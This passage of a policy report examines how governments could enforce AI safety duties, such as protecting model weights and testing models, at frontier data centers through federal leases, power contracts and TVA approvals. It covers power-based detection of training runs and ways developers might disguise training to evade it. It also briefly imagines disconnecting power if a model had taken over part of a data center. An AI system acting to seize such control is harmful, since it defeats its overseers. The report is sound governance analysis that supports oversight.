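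At that rate, an agency would still get about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods, so it would have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone. Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise training. The most effective hid it in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale experiments, a developer using the disguise also needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to get the same result.

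These results are promising, but they come from simulations, not a working data center. The detector recognises a regular cycle, so computing jobs other than training could set it off if they have a similar cycle. It also needs at least two readings a second, while utilities often bill from readings 15 minutes apart. An agency would probably have to install its own meter, and a lease could give it the right to do so.

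In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used real measurements, but from only one Nvidia H200 chip. They clamped a sensor around its power cables and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other computing tasks. From five seconds of data, their software could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They also tried four ways to disguise training, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. An improved detector caught at least 98 percent of the disguised training. An agency would need access to individual chips to use this method, so it is better suited to spot checks than to monitoring a whole campus.

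Neither method measures how much computing a training run uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that inspectors can roughly estimate computing from energy use, but that energy use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate modeling. The estimate wouldn't help much at a gigawatt campus. If the campus uses Nvidia H100 chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and run at 40 percent of their maximum speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. That is the threshold in California's AI safety law, so almost any busy month would use enough energy to cross it, whether or not the developer trained a model.

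Power monitoring could also conflict with strict security. The draft SL5 standard requires power equipment to stop spies from using the power lines to learn what the computers are doing. The same equipment could hide the pattern of power use during training from an agency's meter outside the building. The agency would then need a meter inside the protected area, with safeguards to keep the readings secret.

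### Laws that follow the developer

Several laws place safety obligations on AI developers wherever they build. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main obligations apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their plans for securing unreleased weights. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

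New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 places its obligations on the developer, not on a site.

The EU AI Act covers models offered in the EU, even those trained in Texas. Ansari explains that the law presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

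These laws work much better than a lease when a developer moves a model off the site. A developer that copies its weights to a private data center has the same obligations under SB 53, regardless of where it trained the model. The laws also cover companies that never sought a federal site. A site condition requiring incident reports, risk assessments and public safety plans would mostly duplicate these laws, so an agency could ask tenants for copies of what they already file.

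The laws are weakest on physical security. SB 53 lets a developer choose its own level of protection, so a company could aim for SL2, publish that plan and comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of the cost of a secure campus. SB 53 also counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign government had copied its best model.

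The EU's "adequate" standard is stronger because it expressly covers physical infrastructure, but it doesn't specify which attackers developers must be able to stop. The voluntary code that helps companies comply names non-state hackers and insiders, and leaves developers to identify other likely attackers. Protecting against those two groups, the code's minimum, is close to RAND's SL3. None of these laws expressly requires shielded rooms, isolated networks or the other measures SL5 would need.

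Legislators could write a stricter law, but it would probably have to start with new data centers, whose designs regulators could review before construction.

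## Can the government enforce safety obligations in a land lease?

A lease is a contract, so a federal agency can enforce its terms without an AI safety law. The leasing statutes also give agencies a lot of freedom to set those terms. Punishing a tenant that breaks them is difficult, because a landlord's main threat is eviction, and a government that has waited years for a gigawatt campus will be very reluctant to close it.

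### What the leasing laws allow

The military has the broadest leasing power, under 10 U.S.C. 2667. The secretary of a military department can lease land the department doesn't currently need, on whatever terms the secretary thinks will promote national defense or the public interest. By default, a lease can't last more than five years, and the secretary can revoke it at any time. The secretary can waive either rule by finding that the waiver serves national defense or the public interest.

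A data center lease needs both waivers in practice, because few banks would lend billions of dollars against a lease that the government could revoke at any time. The Army plans 50-year leases for its first two data center projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). Because tenants benefit when the Army gives up its right to revoke a lease, the Army could ask for security terms in return. It could also keep a narrower right to end the lease if the tenant doesn't fix a serious security failure.

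The tenant can pay its rent in services, including ones related to activities on the leased land. An agency might argue that giving government model testers access is such a service and deduct its value from the rent. There is no public sign that any agency has tried this, and the access would be hard to value.

The Energy Department has two main powers to lease property. Its Oak Ridge request relies on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allows leases but sets no maximum term and no procedure for ending them. The department's organization act, in 42 U.S.C. 7256, adds a general power to sign leases that help the department carry out its functions. The same section has separate rules for property the department has acquired at sites it is closing or reconfiguring. Those leases can last 10 years, with an option to renew for longer, and the rent can be below the market rate.

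The Interior Department grants rights-of-way across public land, mainly for power lines, pipelines, roads and power plants. A data center would usually need a separate lease or permit. Under the U.S. Code, the conditions on a right-of-way protect the environment and the public interest in the land it crosses or adjoins, so a duty to protect model weights would fit poorly among them.

| Power | Length | Conditions | Ending it early |
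|---|---|---|---|
| Military, 10 U.S.C. 2667 | Five years, unless the secretary approves more | Terms that promote national defense or the public interest | At any time, unless the secretary waives that right |
| Energy, Atomic Energy Act | No fixed limit | Terms consistent with the act | As the lease provides |
| Energy, closing or reconfigured sites | 10 years, with a possible longer renewal | Terms that promote national security or the public interest | As the lease provides |
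| Interior, rights-of-way | A reasonable term | Mainly protection of the land and its surroundings | After notice and time to fix the problem |

None of these laws mentions AI. But protecting a model from foreign spies clearly serves national defense, so a requirement to do so fits a military lease much better than an electricity tariff. A requirement to test a model for military uses or hacking ability should also fit. Requiring tests for bias or bad medical advice would depend on the vaguer "public interest", which courts may read narrowly, as in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission*.

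### A campus that misses its security standard

Suppose an AI company leases a federal site for the 1-gigawatt campus in the earlier example. The campus cost $50 billion and has to earn about $1 billion a month for four years. The lease requires isolated storage for model weights and a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the building. Two years after the campus opens, engineers have switched off the limit because it slowed their work, and several hundred employees can copy the weights.

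To enforce a safety obligation, the government first has to find out that the tenant has broken it. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that the government may keep inspection rights over projects on its land. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy reserves the right to enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency. That right doesn't clearly cover network logs, staff access lists or the settings on the data limit. The lease should list these separately and let the inspector test the limit by trying to send a large file out of the building.

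The agency then sends a notice that identifies the breach and gives the tenant time to fix it. A single deadline, such as 90 days, would not suit every breach. The tenant can switch the data limit back on within hours, but it may need a year to rebuild the storage so that only a few dozen people can reach the model weights. The lease could require the tenant to move its newest model to a more secure system during the rebuild.

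The Interior Department's rules for rights-of-way show how a statute can handle this stage. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises laws, the holder must get a reasonable time to correct a violation, but the government can suspend activities immediately to protect health, safety or the environment. Terminating an easement normally requires a hearing, but not if the grant provides that it will end when a particular event occurs. A lease could likewise list the events that end it, such as a third failed inspection, which would leave less to argue about.

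If the tenant doesn't fix the problem, the agency could sue for damages. But contract law usually compensates the injured party for its own losses, and the agency has lost almost nothing, because it has received its rent and the land is undamaged. If someone steals the model, the harm falls on the public and is very hard to price.

The agency could also suspend part of the work. For example, it might forbid new training runs or make the tenant disconnect the systems that hold its best model. Stopping the whole campus would cost the tenant about $1 billion a month, which is probably more than a government would impose over a breach that hasn't yet caused a theft.

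### Why eviction is a weak threat

On paper, termination is severe for the tenant. The Oak Ridge terms require a departing tenant to demolish its buildings and restore the land, unless the government decides to keep the buildings without paying for them. After two years, the tenant of the example campus would still have about $25 billion to earn back. It could move or sell its chips, but it would lose the buildings and power equipment.

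The threat of eviction deters the tenant only if the tenant believes it. In the earlier example, extra security cost $2.5 billion. A tenant that saved the whole amount by ignoring the standard would expect to gain unless it thought the chance of eviction was above 10 percent. The real threshold would be higher because an evicted tenant could resell its chips.

A tenant has good reason to think the chance is lower. In July 2026 the Energy Department, NextEra Energy and other companies announced a partnership for a data center hub on the department's land in Paducah, Kentucky. Tamborrino (2026) puts its cost at $100 billion in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*. The developers expect to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites*.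 Kentucky congressman Andy Barr has already promised the state "lasting economic growth", according to w.media's *US DOE partners with Brookfield, NextEra on US$ 100 billion AI data*. An energy secretary who closed such a campus over its network settings would face a fight with Congress, the state and some of the country's largest companies.

Lenders make eviction even slower. If a lease ends, the lender loses the property that secures its loan, so lenders to projects on leased land usually demand their own notice of any breach, extra time to correct it and the right to bring in a new tenant. If the lender in the example gets another 90 days, plus time to take over the project in court, the government could have to wait a year to end the lease, and the weights might be exposed that whole time.

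Under the Oak Ridge terms, a tenant can't pledge the lease as collateral without the Energy Department's written approval, so the department could insist on shorter deadlines for security breaches before it agrees. Lenders could also help with enforcement, because a bank that might lose its collateral has a strong reason to make the tenant pass its inspections.

Evicting a company for breaking its safety obligations could make security worse. Ending the lease frees the company from those obligations unless the lease has terms that still apply to the model weights after they leave the site.

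### Smaller penalties, bonds and staged expansion

A monthly fee would be easier to impose than an eviction. The $2.5 billion for extra security comes to about $52 million a month over four years. Charging more than that for each month of violation would make cheating unprofitable if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught only half, the fee would have to exceed $104 million a month.

Courts will enforce a fee that both sides agreed to in advance if it was a reasonable forecast of harm that is hard to measure. They may refuse if its purpose is to punish. The agency should therefore base the fee on the likely harm from a theft and the cost of extra government monitoring, and record how it made the estimate. Raising the rent would be simpler but far too weak. At an assumed annual rent of $10,000 an acre, the 785 acres originally offered at Paducah would cost less than $8 million a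 year, or about six hours of the example campus's revenue.

A bond would save the government from suing for the fee. The tenant would have a bank or insurer guarantee, say, $500 million, and the agency would draw on the guarantee after a failed inspection. The Energy Department already requires a bond at Oak Ridge to cover demolition and restoration of the land. A bank's letter of credit that pays on demand would be better for security breaches than an ordinary bond, because an insurer might dispute the breach before paying.

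The government has the most leverage over what the tenant hasn't built yet. Suppose a campus can expand in 250-megawatt phases but must pass an inspection before each one. If the chips for the next phase are waiting, every month of delay costs the tenant about $250 million, but nobody has to switch off a working data center. The Oak Ridge request already allows phased projects. This leverage disappears when the last phase opens, so the agency should also make lease renewal depend on the tenant's security record. A 10-year lease with a renewal option would work better for this than a 50-year lease.

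A lease for the example campus could combine these measures:

| Time since the failed inspection | Measure | Rough cost to the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | Repair plan and a second inspection | Small |
| After 30 days | Monthly fee, drawn from the guarantee if unpaid | $104 million a month |
| After 90 days | No further expansion | $250 million a month for each delayed phase |
| After 180 days | Suspension of frontier training | Up to $1 billion a month |
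| Last resort | Termination | Up to $25 billion, less the resale value of the chips |

The amounts depend on the example's assumptions, but a series of smaller penalties is useful at any scale because it lets the agency respond to a minor failure without threatening the whole project.

### When the tenant isn't the AI company

The company that signs the lease may never develop or run an AI model. The Army's partner at Fort Bliss in Texas is Carlyle, an investment firm. At Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, it is CyrusOne, a data center operator backed by the investment firm KKR. The deals are still conditional, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, and the Army Corps of Engineers is to negotiate the leases. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* reports that the developers will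 be able to sell spare computing power commercially.

An AI developer could therefore use computers at Fort Bliss through a chain of contracts. The Army would lease land to a company that Carlyle controls, which might hire an operator. The operator might rent computers to a cloud company, which might rent them to the AI developer. The Army would have a contract only with the Carlyle-controlled company, so it couldn't sue the AI developer for breaking the lease.

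The usual solution is a "flow-down" clause, which makes the tenant put the same duties into its own contracts. The Oak Ridge request uses one for its anti-kickback rules, which the tenant must include in every subcontract. But the request defines a subcontract as an agreement to obtain supplies, services or other inputs. An AI company that buys computing power is a customer, so the same wording wouldn't cover it. A security clause would have to expressly cover customers, including those that buy through a cloud company.

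Even a well-written clause leaves the tenant, the data center's operator, responsible for things it can't see. The operator can guard the building and the network, but an AI company may encrypt its models so that the operator can't read them. The operator then can't certify how many of the AI company's employees can reach the weights. Investment funds would also resist unlimited liability for what a customer's engineers do. They often hold each project in a separate company with few other assets, so the government should ask for a guarantee from the parent company.

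A direct agreement between the agency and the AI company would work better for model security and testing. Before training or storing a frontier model at the site, the company would sign a short contract, accept inspections and post its own guarantee. The tenant would remain responsible for the building and would have to cut off an AI company that refused to sign. This adds paperwork, but very few companies train frontier models, so the agency would need only a handful of these agreements.

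### Vague standards, waivers and changed deals

If a lease only requires "adequate" security, the tenant in the example could argue that it complied. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which here would be the government. The lease should therefore list measures that an inspector can test, and it should name the person who settles disagreements. It also needs a way to update the measures, because a list from 2027 will be out of date long before a 50-year lease ends. One option is a review every two years, with a limit on how much new spending the government can demand at one time.

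A later government might also decide not to enforce the terms. An agency can waive a breach or renegotiate the lease, and outsiders usually can't stop it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that health clinics couldn't sue drug companies for overcharging them in violation of the companies' agreements with the federal government. A neighbor or a rival AI company probably couldn't sue to enforce a lease's security terms either.

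Congress could at least require the government to report when it waives AI security obligations. No rule requires this now, but section 2667 has a similar one for a different obligation. A military tenant whose business would compete with base shops must normally give those shops certain rights, and a secretary who waives that requirement must notify congressional committees and explain why.

The opposite risk is that the government demands more than it agreed to. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) arose from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising favorable accounting treatment. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three banks in the case for having too little capital. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law, but that the government had broken its contracts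 and owed damages.

The Court applied similar reasoning to leases in *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000). Two oil companies had paid $156 million for leases off North Carolina, and a new law then delayed approval of their drilling plans. The government had to return the money. If an agency required an existing campus to add shielded rooms and the lease had no update clause, the government could owe much more.

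A general safety law would carry less risk of damages, because the government normally doesn't owe them when a law that applies to everyone makes a contract harder to perform. If Congress required every frontier data center to protect its model weights, a federal tenant would probably have to comply at its own expense. *Winstar* is therefore mainly a warning against singling out existing tenants and a reason to put the security terms into the lease before anyone signs it.

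### Limits on what the government can ask for

The Constitution restricts some conditions even when a company agrees to them. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*, 2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive government money for fighting HIV/AIDS. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but couldn't use it to control what the groups said outside the program.

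Requiring the tenant to protect model weights at a federal site is well within the program's scope, and requiring confidential test results is unlikely to cause legal trouble. A requirement to publicly endorse the government's view of AI risk would probably fail. A ban on publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because some federal courts have treated publishing computer code as speech, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether model weights deserve the same protection. The ban would be easier to defend if it covered only models trained at the site and rested on specific national-security findings.

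In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida. The local water agency told him to build on less of it or pay for work on public wetlands miles away. The Supreme Court held that such demands, including demands for money, must be closely connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportionate to it.

Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District is a weak precedent for federal leases because Koontz owned his land, while a prospective tenant has no right to federal land. The case matters more for data centers on private land. A county that required model testing in return for a building permit would struggle to show that the tests addressed any harm from the building.

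### What happened when companies broke similar agreements

The closest precedent for a security lease comes from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. T-Mobile, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, signed a security agreement with the government in 2018 to win approval for its merger with Sprint. The committee found that in 2020 and 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and reported some incidents late. In August 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty, its largest until then.

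The case shows that the government can punish a security breach without threatening the whole deal, since undoing the merger would have been as unrealistic as evicting a gigawatt campus. But the penalty came about three years after the violations and equaled less than seven hours of T-Mobile's revenue. The committee had statutory power to impose fines, while a land agency would have to write its penalties into the lease or get similar power from Congress.

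The CHIPS Act has stronger remedies on paper. A chipmaker that takes a federal grant must agree not to expand certain production in China and other countries of concern for 10 years. If it breaks the agreement and doesn't abandon the expansion after a warning, the Commerce Department can demand the whole grant back. The department can also recover the grant gradually if a factory misses its construction deadlines. Repayment would work for a federal loan to a power plant on a leased site, but a tenant that receives only land at market rent has no grant to return.

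Intel's case also shows how easily the government can drop such terms. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. According to Intel, the deal removed the repayment terms on $2.2 billion the company had already received.

The government can use the False Claims Act against contractors that lie about security. The Act lets it recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and it gives whistleblowers a share. In 2021 the defense contractor MORSECORP reported a cybersecurity score of 104, close to the maximum of 110. A consultant later calculated the true score as minus 142. The company didn't correct its report until 2023, after the government had served a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

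Whistleblower rewards under the False Claims Act would be very useful at a data center, because employees may know about a disabled data limit long before an inspector does. But the act mainly covers people who claim money from the government, and a tenant pays the government instead. It would apply more easily if the tenant also had a federal loan. The act also covers people who knowingly hide a debt to the government, so a false security certificate might count if it concealed a fee the tenant owed under the lease. Courts have often refused to treat a fine that nobody has yet imposed as a debt, so the lease should make the fee due automatically when the campus misses the standard. The agency would also have to enforce the standard consistently, because a tenant could argue that a requirement the government knowingly ignored was never important.

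## Can a power contract enforce safety obligations?

A utility can cut off a data center's power from a distant control room, which a landlord can't do. But most utilities must serve any customer that pays and have little reason to check how well a data center protects its AI models. Federal agencies that sell electricity have more freedom. The largest, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), connected one of the world's biggest AI campuses to its grid in November 2026.

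### Three kinds of contract

| Contract | Who signs it | Who approves it | Who could add an AI obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service agreement | The data center and its utility | State utility commission; for public power, usually the utility's own board | The commission or board, within state law |
| Power purchase agreement | A power plant's owner and the buyer, which may be the data center or its supplier | Often nobody reviews the individual contract, though FERC oversees wholesale sales | The seller, or a government that lends to the plant |
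| Interconnection or transmission agreement | The grid's owner or operator, and the power plant, utility or customer | FERC in most of the country; states for many retail connections | FERC for grid security; a state for connections it regulates |

The retail service agreement is the best place for an AI safety obligation because the data center signs it and it already lists the reasons the utility may stop service.

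A power purchase agreement gives much less control. Many technology companies sign purely financial ones, in which they guarantee a plant a fixed price while its electricity goes to the grid. Ending such an agreement would cost the company money but wouldn't cut off power to its chips. The plant's owner also has no obvious reason to ask about model security, although a government lender might. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The loan could have required the plant's customer, Microsoft, to meet a security standard, but Microsoft had agreed to buy the output more than a year earlier.

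An interconnection or transmission agreement can require secure load controls, but it is poorly suited to requiring model testing or protection of model weights because FERC's authority is limited.

### Why an ordinary utility is a poor enforcer

Utilities with a monopoly generally have a duty to serve everyone in their territory. Opponents of Elon Musk's AI company xAI asked why MLGW, Memphis's city-owned utility, had agreed to supply xAI's first data center there. The utility replied that by law it "cannot discriminate or withhold or refuse service" that a customer can reasonably demand and the utility can provide (MLGW, 2024).

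Despite its duty to serve customers, a utility may ask for a deposit, refuse dangerous wiring or make a large customer wait until the grid can carry its load. But these requirements all concern payment or electricity. A utility would need a new legal basis to refuse to connect a company because too many of its engineers could copy a model.

The ban on undue discrimination, which would be a problem for FERC, also restricts utilities. They may treat customers differently if those customers impose different costs or risks on the power system, but training a frontier model doesn't necessarily change the costs or risks a customer imposes.

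A regulated utility may charge and require only what its tariff allows, so it can't add a contract term for just one customer. It can propose a new tariff or a special contract, but the state commission must approve it. The commission would need the power to regulate AI security, and few if any state electricity laws clearly grant that power.

Even with that power, the utility would be judging something it doesn't understand, and it would earn nothing from checking. Suppose the $50 billion, 1-gigawatt campus from the earlier example runs at full power and pays $50 per megawatt-hour, or about $37 million a month. A utility that cut it off over a security failure would lose that revenue and might still have to pay for the lines and power plants it had built for the campus.

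### How TVA approved power for xAI

TVA is a federal corporation that generates electricity for about 10 million people in seven states. It sells most of its power through more than 150 local utilities, including Memphis's, and supplies some large customers directly. Its board sets rates without approval from FERC or a state commission. The president appoints the board members with the Senate's consent.

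TVA's policy requires the board to approve any customer that needs more than 100 megawatts, according to the Memphis Flyer. This gives a federal body formal authority over whether to supply each very large data center, which FERC lacks. The board first used this authority for xAI in November 2024, when it let the Memphis utility supply 150 megawatts. Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said TVA could not refuse the utility's request but could decide when and on what terms to supply the power, according to WKMS's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024).

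The main known condition was that xAI would cut its power use when supplies were tight. Hardiman reported in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* that a person familiar with the company's thinking had said it planned to cut its demand to zero if necessary. So TVA had already made a frontier developer accept an operating obligation in return for power on the schedule the developer wanted.

The Memphis coalition (2024), a group of local opponents, argued that TVA had to complete a federal environmental review before agreeing to serve xAI. Adding AI safety terms to a power contract could make such a review harder for TVA to avoid. Environmental reviews generally apply to decisions an agency is free to make differently, so the more freedom TVA claims to refuse or restrict a customer, the harder it is to argue that it had no choice and therefore needed no review.

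In February 2026 the TVA board voted again to sell power to xAI, starting with 150 megawatts. It is unclear how this vote relates to the 2024 approval. The board had just regained enough members to make decisions, after nearly a year without them, following President Trump's changes to its membership, according to WKMS's *After Trump's shakeup, TVA board votes to keep coal burning* (2026). TVA's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (2026) lists large loads under the board's committee for outside stakeholders and regulation, not under its cybersecurity committee.

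TVA changed its rules in August 2026. It created a separate rate for data centers, which it had previously grouped with manufacturers. The new rate is about 10 percent higher. It took effect on 1 October and is being phased in over three years for existing customers, according to Techstrong.it. Data centers above 5 megawatts also pay for the generating capacity they reserve. The board updated its policy for customers above 100 megawatts to match new connections to TVA's capacity and planned priorities, the Nashville Scene reports.

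At the same meeting, the board agreed to serve xAI, by then part of SpaceX, directly. The company had asked for 100 megawatts for two of its buildings. Direct service lets TVA bind the AI developer itself instead of passing obligations through a local utility. But TVA's announcement (2026) covers cost, reliability and new power plants, and mentions no duty to protect or test models. The board approved the new rate without asking any questions, according to WKMS's *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (2026).

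In late November, TVA connected the company's Colossus 2 data center. Musk said the connection would supply almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm the figure (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Nobody has explained publicly how the 100 megawatts requested in August relates to Musk's figure. Neither side immediately answered questions about the terms (Focal News, 2026, *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid*), so a private security clause is possible, though nothing suggests that one exists.

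TVA has a financial reason to keep such customers happy. Its net income reached $965 million in the first nine months of its fiscal year, and *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA's net income* (DiGangi, 2026) attributes a $220 million increase to data centers. In November, TVA was promoting a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new tariff (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). The higher price evidently hasn't driven every developer away, so TVA probably has some room to ask for more.

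### Would TVA's statute allow a security term?

The TVA Act of 1933 lets TVA's board include any contract terms it judges "necessary or desirable" for carrying out the act's purposes, and a contract may let the board cancel if the buyer breaks those terms. The act's purposes include national defense as well as flood control, navigation and regional development. A requirement to keep foreign spies from stealing a model therefore fits the TVA Act better than it fits the Federal Power Act.

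A developer could answer that Congress meant something narrower. The act's defense language refers to government factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, built to make explosives in the First World War. A court following the reasoning in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* might hold that TVA's defense purpose covers supplying power to military industry but not supervising its customers' software. The board would have a reasonable case for requiring protection of model weights, a weaker one for requiring tests of models' hacking or weapons abilities, and almost none for requiring tests for bias.

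The act creates a further problem when TVA sells through a local public utility, because the utility must sell the power without discrimination between "consumers of the same class". TVA has put data centers in their own class, but it justified that by the cost of supplying them, whereas a class for frontier AI would rest on the danger of a stolen model. TVA could avoid much of this dispute by supplying frontier developers directly.

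Because presidential appointees are in control, a president who wanted an AI term could choose board members who agreed, without asking Congress for a new law. But a later president could appoint a board that waived it.

### Bonneville's more limited power

The Bonneville Power Administration, part of the Energy Department, sells electricity from federal dams in the Pacific Northwest, mostly to public utilities and cooperatives. The Northwest Power Act of 1980 has a special category, the "new large single load", for new or expanded facilities that add at least 10 average megawatts of demand (87,600 megawatt-hours) within 12 months. Any frontier data center would qualify.

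Bonneville doesn't have to serve such a load at the low price it charges other public customers. The local utility can buy the load's power from Bonneville at a separate rate based on the cost of new supplies, or get it elsewhere. Congress designed the category to keep big new customers from using up cheap hydropower. Much like TVA's new rate, it protects other customers from higher costs.

Bonneville would struggle to add an AI obligation because the same law forbids it to sell directly to new industrial customers, so it has no contract with the AI developer. It must also generally offer power to public utilities that ask for it. Its administrator has wide discretion over contract terms, but the law's main aims are reliable and economical power, conservation, and the protection of fish and wildlife. Secure load controls serve those aims, but model testing doesn't. A utility that disliked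 an AI term could also buy the data center's power from another seller. It might still need Bonneville's transmission lines, but a security term in the transmission contract would raise the same discrimination problem as one in a FERC tariff.

### Higher prices, lost priority and curtailment

A seller that could lawfully require AI security would still need a penalty large enough to deter violations. In the lease example, the tenant saved about $52 million a month by ignoring the security standard. A 10 percent surcharge on the campus's power bill would cost the tenant less than $4 million a month. Even if inspectors caught every violation, the surcharge would have to exceed 140 percent to make violations unprofitable, and a regulator would probably not accept that as a fair price for electricity.

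Cutting the campus's power first in a shortage is also a weak penalty. Losing the equivalent of 22 hours of full-power use a year, the level in the Duke estimate for flexible customers, would reduce its annual revenue by about $30 million. Batteries could prevent some of that loss.

Giving a developer lower priority for new power would be a stronger penalty. Skidmore reports that SpaceX plans two more buildings at Colossus 2, which would raise the site's capacity to 1.7 gigawatts. TVA's updated policy already lets it decide when large customers can grow, so it could hold back the next increase until the developer passed an inspection, as in a lease with staged expansion.

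Curtailment can go further by capping the power the campus already uses. Cutting the example campus from 1,000 to 750 megawatts would cost it about $250 million a month, and the utility could check compliance with its own meter. But the developer would choose which computers to turn off. It would probably stop its least valuable work and keep running the model it had failed to protect.

### What disconnection can and can't do

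Disconnection avoids that problem at a site with no other source of power, because everything stops. The utility doesn't need the developer's cooperation or access to the developer's network. In an emergency, such as a model having taken over part of the data center, no other contract remedy is as fast.

Cutting off a data center's power is also indiscriminate, because it stops a hospital's chatbot and the security team's own investigation along with a dangerous training run. It does not recover model weights that a thief has already copied, or prevent a developer with a second copy from continuing elsewhere.

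If a utility cut off xAI's first Colossus data center over xAI's security, it would also interrupt Anthropic, which leases computing power there and might have done nothing wrong. WKMS reports that xAI leased about 15 percent of its computing power to Anthropic for $15 billion a year through 2029. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of the site at 300 megawatts. If both reports describe the same deal, computing there earns about $4 billion a month per gigawatt, four times the figure in the earlier example.

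A sudden cut could also disturb the grid, as happened in 2024 when around 60 data centers in Virginia disconnected at once, according to ThinkTennessee (2026), a policy research group. When there is time, a contract should therefore require the operator to reduce its load in steps, and the utility should disconnect the data center only if the operator refuses.

Disconnection may not work if the campus has its own power plant. Colossus 2 began operating in January 2026 and ran for about ten months before TVA connected it. The company had installed gas turbines across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, because the grid couldn't deliver enough power as soon as the company wanted it, according to Scientific American. By July, the turbines had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. SpaceX has agreed to remove 69 temporary turbines, but Mississippi regulators have upheld its permit for 41 others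 with a combined capacity of 1,200 megawatts, which is close to the data center's present size.

The campus also has batteries. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery* describes a satellite image showing 720 Tesla Megapacks. At roughly 4 megawatt-hours each, they could supply a gigawatt for almost three hours, which is enough time for an orderly shutdown or to start more turbines. TVA could require the company to stop its own generators during a security suspension, but would have to go to court if the company refused.

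### Why non-payment is easier to punish

Utilities already disconnect customers that don't pay. The meter records how much electricity the customer used, the tariff sets the price, and the utility's accounts show whether the customer paid. The customer can end the dispute by paying, and the utility has a reason to act because it is losing money.

Even so, a public utility can't cut off power immediately. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that Memphis's utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill, and let them meet someone able to correct mistakes, before cutting them off. A disagreement over who can copy a model would take much longer to settle than one over a bill, because the evidence would be in the developer's access logs and experts might disagree about whether its defenses were good enough.

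Requiring a certificate in the contract could make the breach almost as easy to prove. Many American utilities won't turn on power to a new building until a local inspector has approved the wiring. TVA could similarly require a developer to deliver a certificate from an approved security assessor every six months. The assessor would judge the networks, staff access and storage of model weights, and TVA would only have to check whether a valid certificate had arrived.

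If a developer doesn't provide the required certificate, TVA could charge a fee and refuse to supply additional power, disconnecting the data center only in an emergency. The assessor would need to be independent of the developer, and someone other than TVA's sales staff should decide whether to grant extra time. CAISI could approve the assessors and hear disputes, although it would need more staff and probably clearer legal authority.

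## How easily can developers avoid the conditions?

Certificates, fees and power cuts work only on a company that has signed the lease or power contract. A developer won't sign if the terms are worse than its next-best option, which therefore limits what a government can ask for. Developers can build on private land, generate their own power, build abroad or split training across smaller sites. Far more capacity is planned on private land, and with on-site power, than on federal sites.

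### Private land

No commercial AI campus is known to be running on the federal sites now on offer. Epoch AI counts 99 large AI data centers worldwide, most of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. The five largest campuses under construction, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee, are all on private land. They should have about 9.1 gigawatts for computing by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Most of the federal projects would open later.

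| Federal land | Planned data center capacity | Expected opening | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 gigawatts, partly on land around the site | In phases, 2028 to 2032 | Leased to OpenAI |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 gigawatts | Complete in 2031 or 2032 | No AI customer named in July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 gigawatt | Not announced | Amentum chosen to negotiate a lease |
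| Fort Bliss, Texas | Not given by the Army | Fiscal year 2027 | Conditional agreement with Carlyle |
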